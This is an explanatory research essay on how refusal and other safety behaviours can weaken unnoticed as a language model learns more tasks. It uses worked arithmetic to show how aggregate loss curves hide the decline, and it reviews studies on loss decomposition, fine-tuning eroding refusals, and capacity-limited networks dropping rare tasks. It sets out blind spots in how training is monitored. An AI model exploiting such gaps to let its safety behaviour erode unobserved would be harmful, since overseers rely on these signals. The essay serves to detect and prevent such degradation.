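# Can safety behaviours degrade unnoticed as a model learns more tasks?

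## What silent degradation means and how an average hides it

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers train it on text that mixes many kinds of work, then train it further to follow instructions and behave safely. During training, they usually watch the average prediction error, plotted as a curve that falls over time. A safety behaviour, such as refusing to help build a weapon, is a small part of what that error is averaged over. Whether such a behaviour can weaken as the model learns more tasks, while the curve still looks healthy, depends partly on how networks learn and partly on arithmetic. The arithmetic is simpler, and it is enough to show what a healthy curve can rule out.

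### Terms

A *task* is a distinguishable kind of input in the training data together with the output it requires, such as translating a sentence, adding two numbers, or refusing a harmful request. Refusal counts as a task because training does not handle safety separately, and the same parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) serve both refusal and translation. A *safety behaviour* is something specific and measurable that developers train a model to do for safety. Refusal is a convenient example because testers can measure it, commonly as an *attack success rate*, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully, so a lower rate is safer.

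The prediction error is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats. For each token of a text, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.05 nats when p is about 0.95, 1 nat when p is about 0.37 (1/e), and 3 nats when p is about 0.05. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, averaged the loss over stretches of 1,024 tokens, and a loss curve today normally plots a similar average.

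The *aggregate loss* is the average over all tokens or examples. The *per-task loss* is the same average over the examples of one task only. A weighted sum connects them. For n tasks with per-task losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ,

L = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ, where the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1.

Each weight is that task's *loss share*. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, write the loss in this form for fine-tuning, which is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. When every token counts equally, a task's loss share is its share of the tokens, regardless of how important they are. A 20-token refusal weighs a tenth as much as a 200-token translation in an average over tokens, but the same in an average over examples.

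*Silent degradation* is a material worsening of one behaviour that does not show in the metrics developers watch. Whether a degradation is silent therefore depends on what the team monitors. A team that watches only the loss can miss a drop in refusals that it would probably notice if it sent the model a few hundred harmful requests every evening.

### Three causes that look alike

If a model that learned thirty tasks refuses harmful requests less reliably than a similar model that learned ten, it may be too small. *Capacity* is how much a model of a given size can store and compute at a given accuracy. In the equation that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to their runs, the loss of a model with a fixed number of parameters levels off however much data it is trained on, and doubling the parameters lowers that floor by only about 5%. A model short of capacity has to do some task less well, but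 the equation describes only the aggregate loss and doesn't determine which task that will be.

A model with ample room can still learn a behaviour poorly if it gets too little training signal. Training lowers the aggregate loss in small steps, and each task influences the direction of a step in proportion to its share of that loss. A behaviour with few examples contributes little to each step, so the model may have only half learned it when training stops.

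When the tasks instead arrive one after another, a model can learn refusal well and then lose it when developers fine-tune it on something else, because the later updates change the same parameters. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) applies the term to refusals and reports that the attack success rates of LLaMA-2 and Mistral models rose after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, sentiment classification or code.

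Each cause has a different remedy. A larger model should relieve a shortage of capacity, and more refusal examples (or heavier weights on them) should relieve a shortage of signal. The usual remedy for overwriting is *replay*, which means mixing examples of earlier behaviour into later training. But the cause can be hard to identify. If refusal improves with size, that alone does not show that capacity was the problem, because Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger models need fewer examples to reach the same loss. The extra size may have made up for scarce examples. A clean test would vary the size while holding the data mix fixed, and vary the mix while holding the size fixed.

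The baseline also depends on whether the model learns tasks in sequence or together. In sequence, "degraded" means worse than an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the later training. When tasks are learned together, there may be no earlier, better state, so the model has to be compared with a second one that learned fewer tasks. No published experiment appears to vary the number of tasks, the size of the model and a safety measure at once, so the evidence on each cause comes from a different kind of study.

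Whichever cause is at work, there are four ways in which the damage can fail to appear on the loss curve.

### Dilution

A refusal behaviour might have a loss share of 0.00001, which is ten tokens in every million. If the behaviour collapses, its per-task loss could rise from 0.05 to 3.00 nats, meaning the typical probability of the right token falls from 95% to 5%. The aggregate loss would then rise by 0.00001 × 2.95, or about 0.00003 nats.

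Whether anyone could notice that shift depends on how much the loss varies for other reasons. Repeating a training run with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights or the data the model sees, gives a slightly different final loss. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, repeated runs of small models with about 51 million active parameters and found a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats, some 120 times the shift. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives about 0.008 nats for a model with 300 million parameters, and Kaplan and colleagues had estimated 0.02. Large runs vary less; in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), a study of training with four-bit numbers, the final losses of three repeats of a trillion-token run were within roughly 0.03 to 0.06% of one another. At an illustrative loss of 2 nats, 0.03% is 0.0006 nats, which is still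 twenty times the shift.

If two checkpoints from a single run are evaluated on the same fixed text, the results are repeatable, so a difference of 0.00003 between them is real and run-to-run noise is not quite the right yardstick for it. But the difference would rest on very little refusal text. Sengupta's held-out sample contains 10,485,760 tokens. At a share of 0.00001, about 105 of them would belong to refusals, which is half of one 200-token answer. One of his training batches, at 65,536 tokens, would contain less than one refusal token on average.

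### Offset

Meanwhile, the model keeps learning its other tasks. If that progress lowers the aggregate loss by 0.001 nats, the gain is about 34 times as large as the increase caused by the collapse of refusal, so the curve still falls by 0.00097 nats. Longer averaging reduces noise but would not reveal the collapse, because the curve would fall even without noise.

Sizeable gains and losses can also cancel out in test scores. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions and then compared its answers on four other tasks item by item. They found that 3.56% of answers had gone from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points. Anyone who looked at accuracy alone would have concluded that almost nothing had changed. This was a mild case from two seeds,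 and it did not involve safety.

The same cancellation can occur between tasks. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) describes adapting a model to Québec French while replaying some standard French. Scores on a reading-comprehension test rose by 9.3%, scores on a sentiment test fell by 7.7%, and the average over tasks stayed flat. Perplexity on standard French, which is the exponential of the loss, improved from 9.62 to 8.47, so the loss fell by about 0.13 nats. The loss was therefore a worse indicator than the average score, because it clearly improved while one of the standard French tasks got worse. *CapTrack* (2026), which sorts tests into groups of capabilities, reports that models with near-zero average change after further training often had substantial losses in particular groups. Robustness and behavioural preferences, which are much more closely related to safety than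 sentiment analysis is, were among the worst affected.

### Absence

If the current training data contain no refusals, refusals have zero weight in the average loss. The loss on refusals could rise from 0.05 nats to 3 or even 30 without changing the average. This can easily happen in fine-tuning. A company that adapts a model to its contracts trains on contracts and plots the loss on contracts, and a validation set drawn from the same files also contains no refusals. A longer run or a larger sample of contracts would not reveal the degradation either.

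A task's weight in the loss is also its weight in each update, so with a weight of zero, no term in the training objective pushes refusal back up when it starts to slip. With dilution, there is at least a weak push. When Heimann and Jacob fine-tuned a small Qwen model on school mathematics, its accuracy in the subject rose from 58.2% to 68.4%, while its refusal of harmful requests fell from 95.5% to 81.0%. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the same divergence widens with more passes through the data.

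### Thresholds

The behaviour collapses outright in the examples of dilution and absence, but smaller changes can matter too. A modest change in one probability can be enough to turn a refusal into compliance, because whether a model refuses depends heavily on how its answer begins. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) notes that many refusals open with one of a few words, such as "Sorry", "Cannot" or "I", and uses the probability of such an opening to detect harmful prompts. The method in *Refusal Tokens* (2024) trains a model to begin each refusal with a dedicated marker, whose probability an operator can use to decide whether the model should refuse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that the difference between Llama and Gemma models with and without safety training was concentrated in the first few tokens of the answer.

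Suppose that for some harmful request the probability of beginning with a refusal falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and that the rest of the probability belongs to a single compliant opening. Under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs the most probable token, it goes from always refusing this request to always complying. The loss on the opening token rises from −ln 0.6 = 0.511 to −ln 0.4 = 0.916, an increase of 0.405 nats. The loss on the later tokens need not change, because each is predicted with the correct opening already in place, and once the text begins with "Sorry", the rest of the refusal can be as easy to predict as before. The increase averages 0.002 nats per token over a 200-token answer, which a developer who plotted the loss on refusals alone might well mistake for noise. In an aggregate where refusals have a share of 0.00001, the increase is 0.00000002 nats per token.

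A complete flip is the extreme case. If the system samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, refusals of this request fall from 60% to 40%, which is serious but gradual. If several compliant openings split the remaining 0.6 so that none exceeds 0.4, the refusal still ranks first. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) illustrate the general point in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* with a correct token that has a probability of 0.28. The token can rank first or third, depending on how its competitors share the rest, but the cross-entropy is the same in both cases.

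Their measurements also limit how far this worry applies. Across 24 models, the proportion of tokens for which the model ranked the correct one first improved with model size, following a power law very similar to that of the loss. The two measures agree well over a large body of text, but they can differ on a single decision, such as the opening of a refusal.

Some evidence connects the opening tokens to behaviour during training. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) found that as a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model was fine-tuned, its confidence in safety-related tokens on harmful prompts fell along with its safety rate. The training data included harmful examples, so the result supports the link between those tokens and refusal but doesn't show how training on a harmless task would affect them.

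### When the damage does show

If the behaviour instead has a loss share of 9% and its loss rises by 1 nat, the aggregate rises by 0.09 nats. That is 25 times the noise that Sengupta measured and more than four times the older estimate of Kaplan and colleagues, so it would be visible on a curve that has flattened out. In general, a rise of Δ nats in the behaviour's loss exceeds noise of size σ in the aggregate only if the loss share is larger than σ/Δ. With Sengupta's noise figure, even the collapse from 0.05 to 3.00 nats needs a share of 0.12%, or about one token in 800, to equal the noise.

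Degradation can go unnoticed even when the affected examples make up a large share of the average. Early in training, the loss falls so steeply that the overall decline can hide a bump of 0.09. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that a small model's accuracy on one language task dropped below chance while its loss fell by a full nat. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found abrupt changes on groups of examples while the average changed smoothly.

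Detection also depends on what the developer plots. On a curve of the refusal loss alone, where refusal has a share of 1, the collapse from 0.05 to 3.00 nats would be obvious, but the flip from 0.6 to 0.4 would still raise the curve by only 0.002. To catch the flip, the developer has to plot the loss on the opening token alone or count how often the model refuses.

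## What splitting the loss curve reveals in language model training

A developer who plots the loss on refusals has already decided that refusals are worth watching. Some researchers have instead split the loss or test scores from an ordinary training run into parts, without choosing a behaviour in advance, and looked for changes that the average had hidden. They found many, but nearly all were improvements. Their work is therefore good evidence that an aggregate curve hides many changes, but much weaker evidence that it hides damage.

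### Many abrupt steps, one smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains how a smooth loss curve could consist of sudden changes. It assumes that a network learns in indivisible pieces, called quanta, such as a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. In this account, the network either has a quantum or lacks it, and learns the most frequently useful quanta first. The paper also assumes that usefulness follows a power law, so the kth quantum in that order helps on a fraction of examples proportional to 1/k^(α+1), for some positive α.

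The smooth curve follows in a few lines. Let the loss on an example be b before the network has learned the quantum that the example needs, and a afterwards. A network with the first n quanta then has an average loss of a, plus (b − a) times the combined frequency of all the quanta it lacks. That combined frequency is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, which gives

L(n) ≈ a + c(b − a)/n^α, where c depends only on α.

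Each step is abrupt, but later steps involve rarer quanta and are therefore smaller, so the total looks like a smooth power law. If every quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to network size, and the loss falls as a power law in size, much as Kaplan and colleagues had observed.

Michaud and colleagues then built a dataset to fit these assumptions. In each of its 500 subtasks, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits of a 100-bit string was odd or even. They set α to 0.4, so the most common subtask made up about 35% of the examples and the rarest about 0.006%. The loss on each subtask stayed flat, then dropped steeply. Because the drops came at different times, the mean loss fell smoothly. A network that guesses has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on these questions, so learning or forgetting the rarest subtask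 would change the mean loss by about 0.00004 nats.

The pattern was less clear in real text. They measured the loss on about 10 million tokens using Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at sizes from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The loss fell abruptly at one size on some tokens, but on most it fell at several sizes. They called these tokens polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes, because several skills may each contribute a little to the prediction.

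They also sorted 10,000 tokens into 400 clusters according to their gradients, which describe how the loss on a token would respond to a small change in each parameter. Many clusters made sense, including one for continuing number sequences. Cluster size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this is only weak support for the theory. They said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and allowed that a smooth process might explain language models more simply. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts how fast the loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with the number of training steps.

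### How POLCA divides the loss

Polygenic tokens make hidden steps hard to find, because even a single token's loss curve may combine several skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues designed POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation) to separate these skills. Training moves a network's parameters through a space with millions of dimensions. POLCA attributes part of each token's change in loss to each of a few dozen directions in that space.

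Kangaslahti and colleagues first chose the directions. At regular intervals during training, they computed the direction in which the loss curved most strongly, ignoring any component along directions they had already chosen. (Formally, this is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.) They expected these directions to capture much of the learning.

They then followed every token's loss along every direction. Between two successive checkpoints, the change attributed to direction b is approximately

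(slope of the token's loss along b) × (distance the parameters moved along b).

POLCA also includes a correction for curvature, but it made little difference in practice. Suppose the parameters move 0.1 units along each of two directions, and a token's loss has a slope of −2 nats per unit along the first and +1.5 along the second. The movement then contributes −0.20 nats in the first direction and +0.15 in the second, but the token's ordinary loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.05. Adding up the contributions from the start of training gives a separate curve for each token in each direction, called the projected loss.

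The researchers first dropped any direction along which the average projected loss rose over the whole of training, reasoning that the rise probably reflected oscillation and not learning. Along each remaining direction, they also dropped every token whose projected loss rose. A clustering algorithm then grouped the remaining curves by shape and timing, one direction at a time, so a token could belong to different clusters in different directions. The researchers counted a cluster as having a hidden breakthrough if its sharpest change of pace came, on average, after the ordinary loss had flattened.

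### Addition and Wikipedia

In their first experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues used a task whose required skills they already knew. They trained a three-layer transformer (the usual architecture for language models) with about 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers, and tracked 5,000 output digits from 1,250 sums. To get a digit right, the model has to add the correct column and sometimes carry a one from the column to its right.

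Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits by position but did not isolate carrying. In the best of these clusters, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA cluster. About 36% of the POLCA clusters had a hidden breakthrough after step 1,000, where the average loss levelled off, while none of the ordinary-loss clusters did.

The comparison somewhat favours POLCA, since the 97% is the best result from 50 directions and the ordinary loss was clustered only once. A set of random directions reached 90%, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from splitting the loss at all. But only 3% of the clusters from random directions had hidden breakthroughs, so the choice of directions seems to matter for finding late changes.

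The English experiment used a three-layer model with 40 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, and followed 12,600 tokens along 30 directions. The analysis excluded four directions because the average projected loss rose along them. Of the remaining 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster that a simple grammatical label could describe. One cluster consisted largely of cases where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained appositives, such as "the capital of France" in "Paris, the capital of France". In some clusters, the projected loss changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth.

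English text has no known correct grouping to check the clusters against, as the carries provide for addition. Kangaslahti and colleagues labelled the clusters automatically by part of speech and then refined the labels by hand, so it is harder to be sure that each cluster corresponds to something the model learned as a unit.

### Subject-verb agreement

Splitting an average is simpler when the subsets are known beforehand, as in tests of grammar. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, studied subject-verb agreement in PolyPythia, a set of Pythia models from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size and many saved checkpoints. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

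Their sentences had either a singular or a plural subject. Some had nothing between the subject and the verb ("The athlete knows"). In others, a second noun came between them, and it either matched the subject in number ("The athlete near the bike knows") or did not ("The athlete near the bikes knows"). These differences gave six subsets, which they examined separately for the verb "to be", for other verbs whose singular form is one token, and for verbs whose singular form is two tokens.

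The models first preferred the more common verb form. They almost always chose "is", which appears about 2.5 times as often as "are" in the training corpus. Between roughly steps 128 and 512, they started to match the verb to the noun immediately before it. Accuracy rose sharply on plural subjects standing alone or followed by a plural noun, but fell sharply on singular subjects followed by a plural noun, because matching the nearest noun gave the wrong verb. After that, accuracy improved on all six subsets as the models came closer to matching the verb to its subject.

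Other verbs went through the same sequence with singular and plural reversed, because their plural form (e.g. "know") is more common. For verbs whose singular form is two tokens long, the changes generally came later and the drop was smaller. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models first learn word frequencies, then pairs of neighbouring words, and then longer patterns, but they present the study as exploratory. The details varied between seeds, and the patterns were less stable in the smallest models.

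An idealised case shows how an average can hide such a drop. A model that always chooses "is" gets the three singular subsets right and the three plural ones wrong, for an average of 50%. If it switches to matching the nearest noun, it gets four of the six right and the average rises to 67%, but its accuracy on singular subjects followed by a plural noun falls from 100% to 0%. In the real models the changes were less complete, and the average improved little and occasionally dipped until steps 256 to 512.

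This is a hidden loss, although a temporary one very early in training. It is also debatable whether the models lost an ability, because they had been getting the singular sentences right only by nearly always predicting "is". Similarly, a model that refused every request would score perfectly on harmful ones, and its score might fall as it learned to answer harmless ones. Also measuring refusals of harmless requests would show that the perfect score had never reflected good judgement.

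### Why the aggregate loss still predicts benchmark scores

Although the aggregate loss curve hides much of what happens during training, it is a rather good guide to a model's average performance. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared the loss at successive checkpoints with scores on 12 benchmarks. At a given loss, models of different sizes scored about the same. The correlation between loss and score was −0.994 on a trivia test and −0.829 on the benchmark where it was weakest, a set of mathematics problems in Chinese. Another 28 models, with varying sizes and amounts of training, largely fit the same relationship between loss and score.

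On four benchmarks, including both sets of mathematics problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb, so even here performance on individual tasks did not simply track the loss.

Later tests have extended the result. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints and found that models with similar training losses also had similar losses on benchmark questions if they had trained on the same data. This held even between transformers and Mamba, a very different architecture, though the main results are averages over the benchmarks. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a single curve across model sizes and several strategies for expanding the training data, with accuracy averaged over five benchmarks. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026)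 call the relationship the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and rely on it in experiments that keep the data fixed.

Performance on single tasks is less reassuring. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. The other 28 were noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or got worse over at least part of the range. Some of this irregularity comes from how performance is measured. Scores on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, which used a different number of answer choices, among other things.

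Models with nearly equal pretraining loss can also perform differently on later tests. *Nexus* (2026) describes a training method that improves results on these tests while leaving the pretraining loss almost unchanged. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), models with similar pretraining losses sometimes performed differently on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, and a model with a lower loss sometimes did worse.

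The quantization model helps explain why the average loss can predict a model's abilities even though it hides the abrupt steps in which the model learns them. If every network learns the quanta in the same order, the average loss determines how many it has learned and therefore which ones. Two models with the same loss would then have the same abilities, however abruptly each acquired them.

For rare skills, though, the loss hardly constrains the order in which a network learns them. In the dataset of 500 subtasks, a network that had learned the 500th but not the 400th would have a mean loss only 0.000015 nats higher than one that had learned the 400th but not the 500th. Average benchmark scores might not distinguish the two networks either. Michaud and colleagues suspected that random starting weights influenced which subtasks their networks learned.

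Adding tasks also changes the training data, and the correspondence between loss and ability is best supported when the data is fixed. Du and colleagues caution that losses on different corpora are not directly comparable, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the pretraining data substantially shifted the relationship between training loss and benchmark loss. A model that has learned thirty tasks could therefore have the same loss as one that has learned ten but quite different abilities. The benchmarks in these two studies test things like knowledge, common sense and reading, and none measures refusal.

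### Losses that the splitting would miss

In the reanalysis by Lourie and colleagues, performance on some tasks got worse as the loss improved. This is the most direct sign here that a lower aggregate loss can accompany a weaker skill. But the reanalysis compared separately trained models, so it doesn't show one model losing a skill it had learned, and it doesn't link the worse performance to the number of tasks.

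An average can also hide a failure within a single piece of text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compares a string of zeros with a string of zeros that ends in a one. As the strings grew longer, their perplexities converged, but the model became far less likely to continue the second string correctly. This happened in a small transformer trained only to copy and in Gemma 3, a general model with four billion parameters. The effect depends on input length, though, and involves no forgetting during training.

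POLCA, as published, would miss most cases where a model loses a skill, because its filter removes tokens whose projected loss rises between the start and end of training. In the English experiment, the filter removed an average of 6,656 of the 12,600 tokens per direction. It can keep tokens whose projected loss rises only temporarily. It can also keep tokens for a skill the model learned and then partly forgot, because their projected loss would still end below where it started.

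Kangaslahti and colleagues found clusters whose projected losses changed in opposite ways. Along one direction, the projected loss on appositives rose when the loss on similar phrases that were not appositives fell, and vice versa, although the falls were generally larger than the rises. This looks like competition between two uses of the same parameters. But a rise along one direction does not mean the model got worse at predicting those phrases, because falls along other directions may have outweighed it.

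Researchers could remove the filter, since the calculation works for rises in loss as well as falls, but they would then need another way to tell a lost skill from oscillation. Kangaslahti and colleagues used only small models, and they expect that finding the directions and saving enough checkpoints could be too expensive for much larger ones.

A more basic difficulty is that rare behaviours supply too few tokens to form a cluster. The clustering in the English experiment required at least 300 tokens per cluster, but a behaviour with a loss share of 0.00001 would contribute, on average, about 0.1 tokens to a sample of 12,600. A developer who wanted POLCA to detect a decline in refusal would have to add hundreds of refusal tokens to the sample, and it would then be easier to start by plotting the loss on those tokens directly.

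## Which features a small network drops from a mixture of 32 tasks

Plotting the loss on refusals would show that refusal had declined, but not why. The model may be too small, though the equation that Kaplan and colleagues fitted does not show which tasks would then suffer. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) work out exactly which ones do in a very simple network. The network drops the features that reduce the average loss least, which tend to belong to rare or complicated tasks. Huang and colleagues then look for the same pattern in language models of up to 4 billion parameters.

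### A network with room for N features

The simple network learns K tasks at once, and task k makes up a fraction πₖ of its examples. Each input is a long list of random numbers. A task's correct answer depends only on certain weighted sums of those numbers, called features, and no two tasks share a feature. The variance of a feature, λ, measures how much of the answer depends on it, so dropping a feature with variance 1 adds four times as much error as dropping one with variance 1/4. A task whose variances fall off slowly is complex, because the network needs many features to answer correctly.

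A shared encoder reduces every input to N numbers, where N is the network's width. A separate decoder for each task then calculates an answer from those numbers, so the tasks compete only for space in the encoder. Training minimises the mixture loss, a small-scale version of the aggregate loss that uses mean squared error instead of cross-entropy and each task's frequency as its loss share.

Huang and colleagues define the *utility* of a feature as the frequency of its task times its variance, or πₖλ. They prove that the best encoder of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility.

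With the best possible decoder, a task's error is the sum of the variances of the features the encoder drops. Each dropped feature therefore adds its utility to the mixture loss, and the encoder minimises that loss by dropping the features with the lowest utilities. Storing blends of several features would not reduce the loss further, by a standard result in linear algebra called Ky Fan's maximum principle.

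When a network drops a feature, the loss on that feature's task rises by the feature's full variance, however rare the task is, but the average loss over the mixture rises by only that variance times the task's frequency. A rare task can therefore fail completely while the average loss barely rises, even when the network has plenty of capacity to learn that task alone.

### A fourth task displaces the third

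Suppose tasks A, B and C make up 70%, 29% and 1% of the examples, and each has three features, with variances of 1, 1/4 and 1/9. A network of width 7 can keep seven of the nine features. It does best by keeping all three of A's, all three of B's and the first of C's. The loss on C is then 1/4 + 1/9, or about 0.36, compared with 1.36 if the network had learned nothing about C.

Now add task D as 10% of the examples, and scale the other frequencies by 0.9 to make room.

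| Task | Frequency | Utilities of its features | Features kept | Own loss | Contribution to mixture loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before D* | | | | | |
| A | 0.70 | 0.700, 0.175, 0.078 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.290, 0.073, 0.032 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.010, 0.003, 0.001 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.004 |
| *After D* | | | | | |
| A | 0.63 | 0.630, 0.158, 0.070 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.261 | 0.261, 0.065, 0.029 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
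| C | 0.009 | 0.009, 0.002, 0.001 | 0 | 1.36 | 0.012 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.100, 0.025, 0.011 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.036 |

D's first feature has a utility of 0.100 and replaces C's first feature, which has a utility of only 0.009. The network now represents none of C's features, and the loss on C rises from 0.36 to 1.36. This adds only about 0.009 to the mixture loss, while D's two missing features add 0.036. A developer who saw the mixture loss rise from 0.004 to 0.048 would have an obvious explanation, since D is new and only partly learned. That explanation would be mostly right, because D accounts for about four-fifths of the rise.

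The loss can also fall while C collapses. If the developer adds D to the training data after the network has learned the other three tasks as well as its width allows, the mixture loss jumps to 0.139 because the network has not yet learned D. The loss then falls to 0.048 as D's first feature replaces C's, so a plot that starts when D is added would show only the improvement.

Adding D makes C collapse only because the network is full and D has a feature with a higher utility than C's first. If D were rarer than C, none of D's features would outrank C's first, and C would lose nothing. With D at 10%, a width of 10 would be enough to keep C's first feature.

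### The theorem in trained networks

The theorem describes the best possible encoder, which training may not find. Huang and colleagues therefore trained networks of different widths on 32 tasks. In one setting, the frequency of the kth task was proportional to 1/k, so the most common task supplied about 25% of the examples and the rarest about 0.8%. The feature variances fell off as in the example above. The networks kept almost exactly the features the theorem predicts, and extra width mainly improved performance on the rarer tasks.

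In a stricter test, each of the 32 tasks had one feature, and all the features had the same variance, so a network of width N should learn exactly the N most common tasks. The results across 17 widths matched this prediction, apart from small deviations caused by gaps between the widths tested.

A task's frequency only partly determines the order in which the network learns features. When the researchers made the rarer tasks more complex, the network learned one feature of the rarest task before the minor features of some more common tasks, because that feature's utility was high enough. Utility still predicted the overall loss. By the same reasoning, a simple safety behaviour with one important feature could survive at a frequency where a complicated one would lose most of its features.

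Longer training did not help with the tasks the network had no room for. When the researchers extended the runs at six widths from 100,000 steps to a million, the loss on those tasks stayed close to that of a network that always guesses the average answer.

### Why a rare task keeps starting over

A narrow network learns a little from each rare example, but loses most of it before the next one arrives. Huang and colleagues explain this cycle with a single neuron that serves one common task and one rare task. Suppose the neuron points along the common task's feature, but tilts towards the rare task's feature by a small angle θ. An update on a rare example multiplies θ by about 1 + 2η, where η is the step size, and an update on a common example multiplies it by about 1 − 2η. If η is 0.01 and one example in every hundred is rare, the rare example increases θ by 2%, but the 99 common examples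 shrink it so much that the full cycle multiplies θ by 1.02 × 0.98⁹⁹, or about 0.14.

With two neurons, each task can have its own. In the researchers' simulation, where the rare task made up 10% of the examples, each neuron came to represent a different task, and the rare task's neuron kept representing it.

The same thing happens in the larger model because tasks stop changing the encoder once the network has learned them. The size of the common tasks' combined gradient is at most proportional to the square root of their remaining reducible loss. In a wide network this loss is small, so the common tasks barely disturb what the encoder has learned for the rare task. A narrow network never fully learns the common tasks, so their gradient keeps undoing what the encoder learns for the rare one.

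A rare feature can stay in the encoder only if its utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature there. At width 7 in the four-task example, the weakest common feature is B's third, with a utility of 0.029. C's first feature has a utility of only 0.009, so any step towards it increases the mixture loss, and later updates on the common tasks reverse that step.

To distinguish forgetting from a shortage of examples, the researchers withheld the rarest task for 64 to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied all the missed examples in one batch. The total number of rare examples stayed the same. At the longest gap, narrow networks learned part of the task from each batch and lost it before the next, whereas wide networks retained enough to build on. With longer gaps, networks of every width retained less of the task at the end of training, but the drop was far steeper in narrow networks.

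Limited capacity, weak signal and overwriting can therefore combine to cause a single failure, even when a model learns all its tasks together. When the network is too narrow to finish learning the common tasks, their updates overwrite what it has learned of the rare task, and the next rare example comes too late to restore it.

### Two invented tasks in OLMo

Language models are much more complicated than a linear encoder, so Huang and colleagues also pretrained open-source OLMo models at five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The runs used up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text over about 50,000 steps. The researchers inserted examples of a task that was very unlikely to appear elsewhere in the text.

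The researchers chose 100 tokens at random from the vocabulary and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, an example consists of two of these tokens and a third that indicates whether the first has the lower value. In the modular addition task, the third token's value is the sum of the other two values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible examples. They trained on half and tested on the rest, so a model could not do well on the test by memorising pairs.

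The most frequent version had roughly 1,000 examples in every batch, and the rarest had one example in every ten batches. At one example per batch, the answer to the comparison task was one token in about 4.2 million, or about a fortieth of the 0.00001 loss share used earlier to illustrate refusal. If a model went from answering perfectly to guessing, its aggregate loss would rise by about 0.0000002 nats.

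Larger models learned much rarer versions of both tasks than smaller ones, and they did better on both training examples and unseen pairs. A given model learned frequent tasks earlier than rare ones. On modular addition, only the larger models trained on more frequent examples suddenly switched from memorising to generalising, a change known as grokking.

Here too, wider spacing of examples left a higher loss on the task, even though the total number of examples was the same in each run. The researchers inserted one example in every batch, 10 examples every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 examples every 100 batches.

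Plotting each model's loss on the inserted task against its loss on general text shows whether a developer can use the aggregate loss to track performance on the task. When the task appeared about 10 to 100 times per batch, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve, so the general loss was a good guide. At one example per batch, the curves separated. The smaller models stopped improving on the task one after another, each at its own level, and larger models with the same general loss did better. Du and colleagues had found that models of different sizes with equal loss scored about equally on common benchmarks, but this does not hold for a sufficiently rare task.

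These runs support the claim that a small model can fail to learn a rare task while its general loss looks good. They compare models of different sizes, or versions of a task with different frequencies, so they do not show a model losing a task because the researchers added others, as C did in the worked example. Experiments that change the number of tasks test that more directly.

### Signs of the mechanism inside the models

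Larger models could also have scored better by learning faster from each example. The researchers therefore looked for the features and gradients their theory predicts.

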